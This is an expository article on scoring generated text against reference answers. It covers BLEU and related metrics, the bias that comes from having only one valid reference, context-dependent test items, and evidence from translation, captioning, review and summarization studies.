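# Scoring Generated Text Against Reference Answers: Multiple Valid Outputs and Context-Dependent Test Sets

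## What does it mean to score generated text against a reference?

Reference-based evaluation gives text written by a computer program a numerical score for how closely it resembles a reference, a text that people have already accepted as a correct answer to the same task. The method became established in machine translation in the early 2000s and spread from there to summaries, image captions and chatbot replies. When *Repairing the Cracked Foundation*, a survey of evaluation practice, appeared in 2022, almost all the common metrics for generated text worked this way. These metrics save labor because people write the references once, and a script can then score any number of systems against them. However, most of these tasks have many correct answers, and the reference is usually just one of them.

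### Inputs, contexts and valid outputs

Suppose someone receives the message "Do you want to go for a run tonight?" and a program has to draft the reply. The message is the input, $x$, any earlier messages between the two people are the context, $c$, and the program's draft is the output, $y$. The people who built the test stored one human reply with the message, such as "Yes, I would love to go for a run", as the reference, $r$. *ΔBLEU* (Galley, Brockett and colleagues, 2015) describes conversation in much the same way, as a history, a message and a response. It also notes the practical problem that natural conversations supply only one response per message.

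The valid set, $V(x,c)$, contains every output that would be correct for that input in that context. For the invitation, it includes "Sure, what time?", "Can't, I'm working late", "Only if we go slowly" and many more. These replies differ in meaning, since an acceptance and a refusal are both valid. A task is open-ended when its valid set is this large and varied. Translation is more constrained because every valid output has to convey what the source sentence conveys, but the wording can still vary a good deal. Nobody can write out the full valid set for either kind of task, so a test set contains only a small sample of it, very often a single output.

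A reference is a text that the evaluators treat as correct. People usually write the references, but the definition does not require it. WMT, an annual conference on machine translation, announced that the references for its 2026 evaluation task come from corrected machine translations or from synthetic generation and selection (WMT, 2026).

A reference-based metric is then a function $m(y,r)$, and a reference-free metric is a function $m(x,c,y)$. Ito, van Deemter and Suzuki (2025), in *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, describe similarity to the reference as a "proxy" for quality. The evaluator wants to know whether $y$ belongs to $V(x,c)$, but a reference-based metric measures how close $y$ is to $r$, which is one member of that set.

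### BLEU

Papineni and colleagues at IBM introduced BLEU in 2002, and it is still a standard baseline. Its raw material is the n-gram, a run of $n$ consecutive words. For each length $n$, BLEU takes the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in the reference:

$$p_n = \frac{\sum_{g} \min\big(\text{count}_y(g),\ \text{count}_r(g)\big)}{\sum_{g} \text{count}_y(g)}$$

Here $g$ runs over the distinct n-grams of the output. The minimum in the numerator "clips" each n-gram's count to its count in the reference, so the output "run run run run" has a single-word precision of 1/4 instead of 1 against a reference that contains "run" once. With several references, $\text{count}_r(g)$ is the highest count of $g$ in any one of them.

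The full score combines the precisions, normally for $n$ from 1 to $N=4$:

$$\text{BLEU} = BP \cdot \exp\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log p_n\right), \qquad BP = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } |y| > |r| \\ e^{\,1-|r|/|y|} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The exponential of the averaged logarithms is a geometric mean. $BP$ is the brevity penalty, and $|y|$ and $|r|$ are the lengths of the output and reference in words. The penalty is needed because precision alone favours short outputs. For example, the one-word reply "Yes" has a single-word precision of 1.

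Ignoring capitals and punctuation, the output "Yes, I would love to come" shares five of its six words with the reference, along with four of its five two-word runs, three of its four three-word runs and two of its three four-word runs. The product of these four fractions is 1/3, and its fourth root is about 0.76. Because the output has six words and the reference has nine, the brevity penalty is $e^{1-9/6}$, or about 0.61. Multiplying the two gives a BLEU score of about 0.46. "Sure, what time?" scores zero because it shares no words with the reference, although a friend would accept it as a reply.

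BLEU uses a geometric mean, which is zero whenever one of its terms is zero. This happens often with short texts, so BLEU adds up the matches over a whole test set before dividing. Banerjee and Lavie (2005) warned in *METEOR* that BLEU scores for single sentences can be meaningless, and later researchers use smoothed variants to score individual sentences.

### Other ways to measure the resemblance

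ROUGE, the usual metric for summaries, divides the number of matching n-grams by the number of n-grams in the reference. It therefore measures how much of the reference the output covers (recall), whereas BLEU measures how much of the output appears in the reference (precision). In the example above, single-word recall is 5/9. A variant, ROUGE-L, replaces the count of matching n-grams with the length of the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order, allowing gaps between the words.

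Banerjee and Lavie's METEOR pairs individual words in the output with words in the reference, matching identical words first, then words with the same stem, then synonyms. It computes precision $P$ and recall $R$ from these pairs and combines them as $10PR/(R+9P)$, which puts most of the weight on recall. It then lowers the result by up to half if the matching words are scattered in short fragments.

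BERTScore does not require words to match. A neural language model turns each word into a vector that reflects the sentence around it, and the metric pairs every word with the most similar word in the other text, then averages the similarities into precision, recall and a combined score. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, give the example of the reference "people like foreign cars", for which BLEU and METEOR both score "people like visiting places abroad" higher than the paraphrase "consumers prefer imported cars".

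Learned metrics fit a model to human ratings. BLEURT, by Sellam and colleagues (2020), fine-tunes a language model to predict a rating from the output and the reference. *COMET*, by Rei, Stewart and colleagues (2020), also uses the source sentence. It encodes the source, output and reference as three vectors and trains on human judgements in two ways. One version predicts the rating directly. The other learns to place the better of two translations closer to the source and the reference than the worse one.

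A judge model is a general-purpose language model prompted to grade the output, with or without a reference. It needs no training on ratings, and the prompt can specify any criterion. It can also explain its grade, though it has its own flaws.

### How researchers test a metric

The standard way to check these metrics is to collect human ratings of a set of outputs and see how closely each metric agrees with them. *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (2025) distinguishes two levels. At the segment level, researchers compare the scores of individual outputs (a segment is a sentence or a short passage). At the system level, they average each system's scores over the test set and compare the averages.

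A metric's agreement with human ratings can be much higher when it is measured across whole systems than across single sentences. On one set of Chinese-to-English translations, Banerjee and Lavie found that METEOR's correlation with human ratings was 0.964 across seven systems, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. For single sentences within a system, it was 0.331. Much of the gap arises because many of the metric's errors cancel when scores are averaged over 920 sentences. Galley and colleagues relied on the same effect in conversation, where they compared scores for batches of 100 replies. But averaging only removes random errors. If a metric scores every free translation too low, a system that translates freely will score too low on a test set of any size.

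For single outputs, a common statistic is Kendall's tau. Researchers take pairs of translations of the same sentence that human raters have clearly ranked and count how often the metric agrees (concordant) and disagrees (discordant):

$$\tau = \frac{\text{concordant} - \text{discordant}}{\text{concordant} + \text{discordant}}$$

Rei and colleagues report a tau of 0.248 for BLEU on English-to-German translation and 0.427 for the ranking version of COMET. This means that BLEU gave a higher score to the translation that people preferred in about 62 of 100 pairs and COMET did so in about 71, compared with 50 for random guessing. These were the easy pairs, since the data excluded any two translations whose human ratings were within 25 points of each other.

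To compare a metric's scores for whole systems with human ratings, researchers long used Pearson's correlation, which measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line. *Mind Which Bird You Favour* (2026) recounts that they moved away from it because a single very good or very bad system can dominate the result. Pairwise accuracy, which Kocmi and colleagues introduced in 2021, counts how many pairs of systems the metric puts in the same order as the human raters. Its successor, soft pairwise accuracy, also accounts for how certain each ordering is, so a metric loses little for reversing two systems that people can barely tell apart.

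WMT runs the largest regular comparison of this kind. In *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) scored dozens of metrics against human ratings in 14 language pairs with references. For most of these language pairs, annotators marked the errors in each translation and then rated it from 0 to 100 on a slider. The system column below gives soft pairwise accuracy. The segment column compares translations of the same passage two at a time and gives the share of comparisons in which the metric ranked or tied them as the annotators did.

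| Metric | What it uses | System | Segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | output, reference | 0.770 | 0.543 |
| BERTScore | output, reference | 0.770 | 0.553 |
| COMET-22 | source, output, reference | 0.709 | 0.539 |
| GPT-4.1 as judge | source, output | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| Control | output only | 0.572 | 0.494 |
| Control | source only | 0.509 | 0.193 |

The two controls are the most instructive rows. The source-only model gives every translation of a passage the same score, so its figures are roughly what a metric earns with no information about the outputs. The output-only model cannot measure whether a translation is faithful, yet at the segment level it comes within five points of BLEU and slightly ahead of GPT-4.1. The organisers were surprised by how well BLEU and similar metrics did, and pointed to passages that were fewer, longer and harder than in earlier years, and to a wider spread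 of languages. The exact order may therefore not hold elsewhere. The gap between the two columns is an old pattern, though, and it limits what we can conclude from a good system-level figure. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* separates choosing the best model from describing how good that model is. A metric can be reliable enough for choosing a model and still be a poor guide to whether a given output is correct.

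### When the right answer depends on context

So far $c$ has done no work. To see when it matters, let $V(x)$ be the set of outputs that a competent reader would accept after reading the input alone. A test item is context-dependent if the context rules at least one of them out:

$$V(x) \setminus V(x,c) \neq \varnothing$$

Suppose the person who received the invitation had written an hour earlier, "I sprained my ankle this morning." The reply "Yes, I would love to go for a run" would be acceptable given only the invitation but is wrong given the earlier message, so the item is context-dependent. If the earlier message had been "The rain has stopped", it would not rule out any replies, and the item would have a context without being context-dependent. Context can also make new replies acceptable, such as "Not on this ankle!", which would puzzle a reader who saw only the invitation. The definition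 ignores these additional replies because a system that disregards the context can answer correctly without them.

Translation is a cleaner example. French has no neuter pronoun for things, so English "it" becomes "il" or "elle" according to the gender of the noun it stands for. Given only "It works well", a translator may write "Il marche bien" or "Elle marche bien", and both belong to $V(x)$. If the previous sentence was "I bought a car", translated with the feminine noun "voiture", only "elle" is valid. The context must sometimes include the French already written, because "bicycle" can become the masculine "vélo" or the feminine "bicyclette", and the pronoun has to agree with the noun the translator chose.

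A benchmark that scores text in this way can fail to be valid for two reasons. First, the metric may give low scores to outputs in $V(x,c)$ or high scores to outputs outside it. Second, the test items may not require the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure. For example, a conversation test may supply ten earlier turns with every message and still consist mostly of messages that anyone could answer without reading those turns. A high score on such a test would not be evidence that a system uses context, however accurate the metric.

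The definition of a context-dependent item answers only part of that second question, since it requires just one excluded output. A system that always writes "elle", regardless of context, will still translate the sentence about the car correctly. Similarly, "Sorry, I can't tonight" is a valid reply to the invitation whether or not anyone has sprained an ankle.

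## Why does a single reference misjudge correct outputs?

Comparing outputs with a single reference can make good systems look worse than they are, because valid outputs that differ from the reference get low scores. It can also hide mistakes that any reader would notice, because an invalid output can score high if it resembles the reference.

### Both errors in one example

Suppose the person invited to go for a run in the earlier example had written that morning, "I've been looking forward to a run all week." The reference is "i would love to go". BLEU-2 is BLEU with $N=2$, so it uses only single words and pairs of adjacent words. The reference contains four such pairs: "i would", "would love", "love to" and "to go".

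| Draft reply | Valid? | $p_1$ | $p_2$ | $BP$ | BLEU-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sure give me ten minutes | yes | 0/5 | 0/4 | 1 | 0 |
| yes happy to go | yes | 2/4 | 1/3 | 0.78 | 0.32 |
| i would hate to go | no | 4/5 | 2/4 | 1 | 0.63 |

The refusal shares "i", "would", "to" and "go" with the reference, along with the runs "i would" and "to go". It has five words, as the reference does, so there is no brevity penalty:

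$$\text{BLEU-2} = 1 \cdot \sqrt{\tfrac{4}{5} \cdot \tfrac{2}{4}} = \sqrt{0.4} \approx 0.63$$

The only invalid draft gets the highest score. BLEU gives "love" the same weight as "to", although "love" is the word that signals acceptance. Standard BLEU, which counts matching runs of one to four words, would give the refusal zero if it were scored alone, because none of its three-word runs match. But in a whole test set, the refusal would still add four matching words and two matching two-word runs to the totals, while "sure give me ten minutes" would add nothing.

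The refusal is invalid only because of the morning's message. Without that message, it would be a rude but possible reply, yet its score would still be 0.63 because $m(y,r)$ does not take the context as an argument.

A correct output can score low because it expresses the reference's meaning in other words. When Papineni and colleagues introduced BLEU, they noted that a system that writes "East Asian economy" loses heavily on the longer n-grams if all the references happen to read "economy of East Asia". A correct output can also differ in meaning from the reference, as when one accepts an invitation and the other declines it, and a list of synonyms would not fix the score in that case.

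A faulty reference can produce a falsely high score, as can a chance resemblance. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* describes table-to-text datasets whose human-written descriptions contain facts that are not in the table. A system that invents similar facts then gets credit for them.

### How much BLEU leaves open

BLEU lets an n-gram match anywhere in the reference, so a legitimate change of word order lowers the score only slightly. In *Re-evaluating the Role of Bleu in Machine Translation Research*, Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn (2006) calculated how much other reordering this allows. One of their examples, a machine translation about a man boarding a plane to Miami, has 18 words and punctuation marks, and 10 of its 17 two-word runs occur in at least one of four references. Cutting the sentence at every two-word run that does not match gives 18 − 10 = 8 pieces. Shuffling these pieces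 cannot break any longer run that matches a reference, because the two-word runs within it also match and so it lies inside a single piece.

In general, an output with $k$ words and $b$ matching two-word runs can appear in

$$(k-b)!$$

orders without losing any BLEU. For the sentence about Miami that is 8!, or 40,320. One of these versions begins "which will he was, when taken appeared calm". The refusal in the table has $k=5$ and $b=2$, so it has 3! = 6 orders with a BLEU-2 of at least 0.63, including "to go hate i would". Words that match nothing are free to change too. Callison-Burch and colleagues point out that "black" and "helicopters" would serve as well as "when" and "taken" in their example.

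The number of orders exceeded $10^{73}$ for some sentences from one of the best-scoring systems in a 2005 evaluation by NIST, the US standards agency. The count falls as a translation gets closer to a reference. This argument is theoretical. Current systems rarely write scrambled sentences, so it shows how coarse BLEU is but not which mistakes to expect.

Two real translations from the same evaluation are better evidence. The reference reported that Kharazi, an Iranian, would boycott a conference. The first translation left out the boycott, and two judges gave it 3 and 2 out of 5 for how much of the meaning it conveyed. The second kept all the content, with "will not attend" for "would boycott" and "interfering" for "meddling", and received 5 and 4. Yet their n-gram matches with the reference were nearly the same. The first matched 27 single words, 20 two-word runs, 15 three-word runs and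 10 four-word runs, and the second matched 24, 19, 15 and 12.

Caglayan, Madhyastha and Specia (2020), in *Curious Case of Language Generation Evaluation Metrics*, tested the same weakness by damaging correct texts. They used COCO, a captioning dataset with five human captions per image, and treated one caption per image as a system's output and the other four as references. The undamaged captions had a BLEU score of 19.95 (on a scale of 0 to 100). Replacing every "a" with a placeholder lowered the score to 9.20. Replacing the same number of randomly chosen content words lowered it only to 13.63, although a caption without its nouns and verbs is far less useful than one without its articles.

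They also changed every "woman" to "man", which lowered BLEU from 19.96 to 19.63. Only about one word in 185 changed, so we should expect a small drop. But a captioning system that called every woman a man would score almost as well on this test as one that did not.

### The bias towards common answers

False low scores affect unusual valid outputs more than common ones, as a small model shows. They would do less harm if they affected all valid outputs equally.

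Suppose people's replies to a message fall into four meanings, all of them valid, with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The reference is one person's reply, drawn at random. An output scores 1 if it has the same meaning as the reference and 0 if it does not. If people give meaning $k$ with probability $p_k$ and a system gives it with probability $q_k$, the system's expected score is

$$E = \sum_{k} q_k\, p_k$$

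A system that always gives the most common meaning has an expected score of 0.40. A system that answers as people do has $q_k = p_k$, so its expected score is 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.30. A system that always gives the least common meaning has an expected score of 0.10. All three systems always answer correctly. Since $E$ is a weighted average of the four probabilities, it cannot exceed 0.40, and a system reaches 0.40 only by giving the most common meaning every time.

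The advantage is large enough to offset real mistakes. If the first system gives an invalid reply, which scores 0, to a quarter of the messages, its expected score is 0.75 × 0.40 = 0.30. The system that answers as people do has the same expected score, even though it is always right.

The model assumes that there is one reference, that the system cannot tell which reply the test's builders stored, and that all four meanings are equally good. The last assumption is open to challenge, because people may prefer a reply for being better, and then part of its advantage is deserved. The model also leaves out the partial credit that real metrics give. With partial credit, the highest-scoring reply need not be one that people commonly give. A vague reply that scored 0.5 against each of the four meanings would have an expected score of 0.50, higher than any of the definite replies.

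Chan, Ni and colleagues (2022) make this argument for captions in *Distribution Aware Metrics for Conditional Natural Language Generation*. Five people described a photograph of a kitchen, and details such as a red robe, a man cooking and the direction of the pair's gaze each appeared in only one or a few descriptions. A leading captioning model wrote "A woman sitting in a kitchen next to a man" in all ten samples the researchers drew. Any further detail would have risked a mismatch. Chan and colleagues argue that metrics encourage such captions whether they average over several references or take the best match among them.

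If the bias is real, systems should be able to outscore the people who wrote the references. Caglayan and colleagues checked this with a leave-one-out test. They took datasets with several sets of human texts, scored each set in turn against the remaining ones, and then scored a system's outputs against the same remaining sets. These are the average BLEU scores:

| Task | Human texts | System outputs |
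|---|---|---|
| Chinese-to-English translation | 38.2 | 41.8 |
| English image captions | 19.5 | 30.3 |
| English video captions | 24.1 | 30.6 |
| Chinese video captions | 17.3 | 25.3 |

The systems scored higher than the human texts every time, and by a wider margin in captioning, where people have more freedom in what to mention. Other metrics agreed less consistently. METEOR scored the human texts slightly higher in translation and in English video captions. The test included no human ratings, so by itself it cannot rule out that the systems wrote better captions than people did. However, Chan and colleagues note that human raters tend to prefer the human captions.

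Caglayan and colleagues then searched each training set for the sentence that would earn the highest BLEU if a system gave it as the answer to every test item. For MSVD, a set of short videos with up to 41 captions each, the sentence was "A man is playing". It scored 30.6, while the best system at the time scored 47.9. For Japanese image captions, a sentence about a person skiing scored 16.3, while a system that captioned the images in English and translated the captions scored 12.7. For conversation, "Where do you want to go?" scored 3.8, compared with 4.5 for a basic neural model and 6.2 for the best one.

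These figures are upper limits, because the researchers picked each sentence by its score on the test set. The trick also worked much less well on COCO, where the best single sentence scored 9.1 and a strong system 34.4. It largely failed under CIDEr, a captioning metric that gives more weight to rare n-grams, where "A man is playing" scored 0.15 and the best system 0.78. Giving less weight to common phrases therefore removes much of the reward for stock wording, but it does not help a system that gives a rare, valid answer, since that answer still does not match the reference.

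### What a better measure of similarity can fix

BERTScore and similar metrics can give credit for synonyms, and they weigh words more sensibly than BLEU does. In the test that damaged COCO captions, BERTScore fell from 0.551 to 0.480 without the articles and to 0.413 without the content words, whereas BLEU fell further without the articles. *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (2025) also describes BERTScore as closer to human judgement than ROUGE on translation and long texts, but adds that reference-based metrics as a group agree poorly with people's preferences on long outputs.

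A better similarity metric cannot help when a valid answer means something different from the reference. Suppose the reference accepts an invitation, nothing in the context rules out a refusal, and a system writes "can't, i'm working late". Even a metric that measured meaning perfectly would score the two as far apart, because one accepts and the other refuses. The metric in the four-meanings model already gives full credit to every paraphrase of the reference and none to anything else, so the gap between 0.40 and 0.30 would remain even if the problem of synonyms were completely solved.

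How much this matters depends on the task. In *One Reference or Many*, Chitale, Shetye and colleagues (2026) measured how much the human references for one input differ in meaning, on a scale where 1 is the variety among texts picked at random from the whole dataset. Translation scored 0.15 and conversation 0.92, so two good replies to the same message differ nearly as much as replies to different messages. Closeness to one reference reply is therefore weak evidence that a reply is correct, however well a metric measures it. *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (2016) found that metrics based on word vectors did no better than BLEU in conversation, correlating weakly or not at all with human ratings.

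A system can also game BERTScore by giving the same sentence for every input. On English video captions, one sentence about a man working out in front of a group scored 0.500, compared with 0.605 for a trained system. In conversation, a stock question scored 0.225, compared with 0.289 for the best model.

According to *Repairing the Cracked Foundation*, a learned metric can generalise from the reference to other valid outputs only if the references cover the task well and the metric is flexible enough to fill in what they leave out. The survey judged the evidence negative as of 2022, because simple adversarial examples still broke existing metrics. Metrics that also use the source sentence, such as COMET, have a better chance in principle, because the source contains information about correct translations that the reference does not.

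### Do the errors average out?

Papineni and colleagues, who invented BLEU, relied on averaging to cancel its errors on single sentences, writing that "quantity leads to quality". They argued that the effect of wording cancels out in comparisons because BLEU treats all systems similarly and the references come from several translators with different styles.

They also tested whether one reference would be enough. For each of 40 news stories, they picked one of four reference translations at random, then scored three commercial translation programs and two human translators against these references. The five ranked in the same order as with all four references. They concluded that a large test set with a single reference is enough, provided the references do not all come from the same translator.

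To see what this argument needs, split a system's average score into three parts:

$$\bar m_s = \mu_s + b_s + \bar\varepsilon_s$$

Here $\mu_s$ is the quality of system $s$, $b_s$ is the amount by which the metric consistently over- or underrates that system, and $\bar\varepsilon_s$ is the average of the random errors. Adding test items shrinks only $\bar\varepsilon_s$. The bias $b_s$ cancels when comparing systems A and B only if $b_A = b_B$, which fails when one system's outputs are more typical than the other's.

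The four-meanings model shows how badly single-reference scoring can fail. A system that always gives the most common meaning and one that answers as people do are equally good, so a fair test should favor each half the time. With 100 test items, the first system scores higher in about 94% of tests. With 1,000 items it practically always does, so a larger test set makes the wrong conclusion more certain. Using many translators stops a system from gaining an advantage by sounding like one particular translator, but it doesn't remove this bias, which appears even though the model draws every reference at random from the whole population.

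In *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*, Wei and Jia (2021) estimated how much of metrics' error is systematic and how much is random. They used resampling on 1,324 pairs of translation systems to estimate how often a metric would pick the worse system of a pair. For BLEU the rate was 14.1%, and it would still be 12.7% with perfect human labels and an unlimited test set, so more test items would hardly help. BERTScore's systematic error was smaller in translation, at 8.6%. In summarization it was 33.8%, compared with 29.4% for ROUGE, although that estimate rests on only 17 systems.

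Their figures count all systematic error, including any unrelated to typical wording. The figures also support part of the original defence. BLEU ranked most pairs of translation systems correctly, and because a metric's random error is so small, some metrics did better than a human evaluation with few ratings.

A metric's systematic error can differ between systems even when the metric agrees well with human ratings overall. *A Measure of the System Dependence of Automated Metrics* (von Däniken, Deriu and Cieliebak, 2024) examines XCOMET, the learned metric that correlated best with human ratings in WMT's 2023 comparison. For each system, it estimates the human rating that corresponds to a given XCOMET score. Ranking systems by their average scores is reliable only if this relationship is the same for every system. In Chinese-to-English translation, an XCOMET score of 0.7 corresponded to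 a human rating of −5.2 for the system that people rated best and −10.2 for the one they rated worst (annotators subtract points for errors). As a result, XCOMET ranked the worst of the 15 systems twelfth. The analysis does not establish which features of the outputs caused the difference.

Callison-Burch and colleagues had found a more striking case in the 2005 NIST evaluation of Arabic-to-English translation. The entry that human judges ranked first of seven came sixth on BLEU. English speakers had produced it by choosing among machine-generated phrases and editing the result. The other six were statistical systems trained on the same translated texts, and most were tuned to maximise BLEU. BLEU scores accounted for 87% of the variation in the judges' adequacy ratings among these six systems, but only 14% when the seventh entry was included. One unusual entry is weak evidence, but the researchers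 also found that BLEU greatly underrated Systran, a translation program built on hand-written rules, when they compared it with two statistical systems on 300 French sentences.

In conversation, averaging can fail even when there are very few systems to rank. *Towards an Automatic Turing Test* (2017) compared four sources of replies, one of them human, and found that word-overlap metrics did not rank them in the same order as people did.

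Current language models differ in how typical their answers are. Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, gave 105 models 96 prompts such as "Name a tree", each with many correct answers, and measured how unexpected each model's answers were given those of all the others. The averages ranged from 1.00 to 5.30 bits, where each additional bit means that the answers are half as likely. "Oak" made up 95% of the models' answers, whereas 31% of people named it first in an older study of American students. Across the 20 categories with human data, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers on average and 36% of the people's. If the reference were one student's answer, a model that always wrote "oak" would match it 31% of the time, and a model that always named a rarer tree would match it less often even though its answers were also correct.

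Models also differ in how much their own answers vary. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) drew ten answers per prompt from each of 20 models and counted how many were meaningfully different. The smallest model in Google's Gemma 2 family averaged 5.66 and the largest 3.03. But repeating an answer helps a model's score only if that answer is a common one. In Parikh's census, Claude Fable 5 named gouda as its cheese in all eight runs, while most models named cheddar.

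Callison-Burch and colleagues concluded that BLEU is suitable for tracking gradual changes to one system and for comparing systems that work in similar ways, but not for comparing very different ones. That advice assumes that successive versions of a system give about equally typical answers. Two releases of DeepSeek's V3 that share a base model scored 1.61 and 3.23 bits in the census, so further training alone can change how typical a system's answers are.

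## How large is the error, and in which tasks?

Scoring against a single reference should cause the largest errors in tasks where correct answers to the same input vary most, so errors should be larger in conversation than in translation. The disagreement between metrics and human raters does not follow this pattern exactly, because it also depends on how good the outputs are and which qualities the raters judge.

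### Measuring how varied the valid outputs are

Chitale and colleagues used datasets with several human references per input and measured how much the references varied with von Neumann entropy, a quantity from quantum physics. They took the idea from *The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022), which used it to build a general measure of diversity.

A language model first turns each reference into a vector. The similarity of two references is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The similarities of all $N$ references go into an $N \times N$ matrix, which is then divided by $N$. For two references with similarity $s$, the matrix and its eigenvalues are

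$$\rho = \frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & s \\ s & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \lambda_1 = \frac{1+s}{2}, \qquad \lambda_2 = \frac{1-s}{2}$$

The eigenvalues always add up to 1, because each of the $N$ diagonal entries is $1/N$, and they are never negative. They can therefore go into the usual formula for entropy as if they were probabilities:

$$S = -\sum_i \lambda_i \log_2 \lambda_i$$

If the two references have a similarity of 0.8, the eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.1 and the entropy is 0.47 bits. If the similarity is 0.2, the eigenvalues are 0.6 and 0.4 and the entropy is 0.97 bits. The entropy ranges from 0 bits for identical references to 1 bit for references with a similarity of 0. Friedman and Dieng interpret such a value as an effective number of distinct texts, which here is $2^S$, or about 1.4 for the similar pair and 1.96 for the dissimilar one.

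In practice, even unrelated texts rarely have a similarity of 0, so the theoretical maximum is out of reach. Chitale and colleagues therefore divide $S$ by $S_{\text{random}}$, the average entropy of $N$ texts drawn at random from all the references for that task:

$$\hat H = \frac{S}{S_{\text{random}}}$$

Suppose two random texts typically have a similarity of 0.4, which gives 0.88 bits. The pair with a similarity of 0.8 then has an $\hat H$ of 0.47/0.88, or about 0.53. The averages for six tasks were as follows:

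| Task | Test items | Median references per item | $\hat H$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 3,003 | 2 | 0.15 |
| Paraphrase | 3,246 | 3 | 0.35 |
| Peer review | 3,659 | 4 | 0.61 |
| Image captioning | 1,000 | 5 | 0.62 |
| Story writing | 2,761 | 3 | 0.90 |
| Conversation | 1,142 | 5 | 0.92 |

If random texts had a similarity of 0.4 in every task, an $\hat H$ of 0.15 would correspond to a similarity of about 0.96 between two references, and an $\hat H$ of 0.92 to about 0.5, barely above random texts.

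Using a different model to produce the vectors could change these values. The values for each task also come from a single dataset. The translations, for example, are English-to-German and come from research on translating the names of people, places and works, so literary translation might well score higher. The difference between stories and conversation is too small to mean much by itself. However, *What Comes Next?* (2023), which used different measures of variation, also found that conversation was the most open-ended of the tasks it studied and that stories varied less.

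Entropy describes how much people's answers vary. It does not measure how badly a metric misjudges them, which requires human ratings of systems' outputs.

### Peer reviews and image captions

Chitale and colleagues compared four versions of Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, on writing reviews of machine-learning papers. One had no extra training. The other three were trained on human reviews: one on the most confident reviewer's text for each paper, one on every review separately, and one on a single review per paper that merged all the reviewers' points.

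The researchers scored each output against the original reviews, about four per paper, and averaged the results. Thirty graduate researchers also ranked the four systems' outputs on 50 papers from 1 (best) to 4 (worst) by how much of the original reviews' content each output covered. In the table, ROUGE-L F1 combines precision and recall into one number, and all ROUGE scores and BERTScores are on a scale of 0 to 100.

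| Trained on | ROUGE-L F1 | ROUGE-L recall | BERTScore | ROUGE-L F1 against merged review | Average human rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 19.85 | 19.94 | 83.62 | 21.26 | 2.51 |
| Most confident review | 18.69 | 19.51 | 83.90 | 19.41 | 2.81 |
| All reviews separately | 18.90 | 18.81 | 84.04 | 19.04 | 2.98 |
| Merged review | 18.61 | 23.76 | 84.16 | 24.68 | 1.70 |

ROUGE-L F1 ranks the system trained on merged reviews last, nearly tied with the one trained on the most confident review, but people ranked it first. Its precision is low (16.76, compared with 21.65 to 22.80 for the others) because its outputs include points from several reviewers, and any one reviewer made only some of them. BERTScore ranks this system first but ranks the untrained model last, although people ranked that model second.

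Recall and F1 against the merged review are the two columns that match the human order exactly. Recall does not penalise a system for making points that a particular reviewer left out. Switching to the merged reference moves one system from last place to first in F1, even though the outputs are the same. That system has an advantage here because it learned to write merged reviews, but the other three did not, and the merged reference puts them in the human order too.

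Coverage is only one criterion, however, and recall and merged references naturally favour it. The raters did not judge whether the criticisms were correct or would help the papers' authors. The result shows that F1 against individual reviews is a poor measure of coverage, but not that the system trained on merged reviews wrote the best reviews overall. Length does not fully explain the raters' choices, because the untrained model came second with the shortest reviews, which averaged 435 tokens (words or pieces of words).

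For captions, five people used a broader criterion, ranking the output of four systems on 50 images by how accurately and naturally it described the main features. The system trained on merged captions again came first, with an average rank of 1.87, compared with 2.64 for the one trained on all the captions separately and 2.68 for the one trained on a single caption per image. But its ROUGE-L F1 against the original captions was the lowest of the three, at 0.321 compared with 0.372 and 0.366.

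Using recall did not help here. The untrained captioning model wrote about 128 tokens per image, whereas people wrote about 14, and it had the highest recall of the four systems but the worst human rank, 2.82. F1 penalized this model too heavily, giving it 0.106, less than a third of the next-lowest score, although people ranked it only slightly below two of the others. LongCLIPScore, a reference-free metric that compares the caption with the image, ranked all four systems in the same order as the raters.

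### Summaries

A benchmark with one reference per document usually doesn't show how the results would change if someone else had written that reference. *References Matter* (2025) tested this on three summarization datasets with several references per document. SummEval has 100 news articles with 11 human summaries each, GUMSum has 48 documents from 12 genres with five each, and DUC2004 has 489 news documents, most with four. The DUC2004 summaries are at most 75 characters long.

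When each human summary was scored against the other human summaries of the same document, the average ROUGE-L score out of 100 was 28.5 on SummEval, 27.5 on GUMSum and 24.9 on DUC2004. A competent summary can therefore get a low ROUGE-L score.

The scores also varied widely between people. On SummEval, the highest and lowest ROUGE-1 scores among human summaries of the same article were about 35 points apart on average. The gap among systems' summaries of the same article was less than 20 points, and it was much smaller among recent language models. The researchers caution that the two ranges are not strictly comparable, because the human and system summaries were scored against different sets of references.

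One of the 11 reference summaries in SummEval is the original, which consists of highlights taken from the news website. Most users of the dataset treat it as the correct answer, but when scored against the other ten, it did worse than every system's output on all but one of the n-gram metrics. This may be partly because it is a poor summary, since earlier studies had found irrelevant facts and links to other articles in such highlights.

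#### Do different references give the same ranking?

To find out whether such differences cancel over a whole dataset, the researchers drew one reference at random for each document, scored every system and ranked the systems by their average scores. They did this 100 times and compared the resulting rankings with one another using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical. The averages were:

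| Metric | SummEval (20 systems) | GUMSum (4 systems) | DUC2004 (4 systems) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.88 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.99 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.98 |
| METEOR | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.89 |
| BERTScore | 0.79 | 0.17 | 0.71 |
| BLEURT | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

A tau of 0.38 means two draws of references put about 31% of system pairs in opposite orders. For BLEURT, with a tau of 0.86, the figure is 7%. In the worst case for BLEU on SummEval, tau was −0.27, so switching between two equally legitimate sets of references reversed the order of more than half of the pairs.

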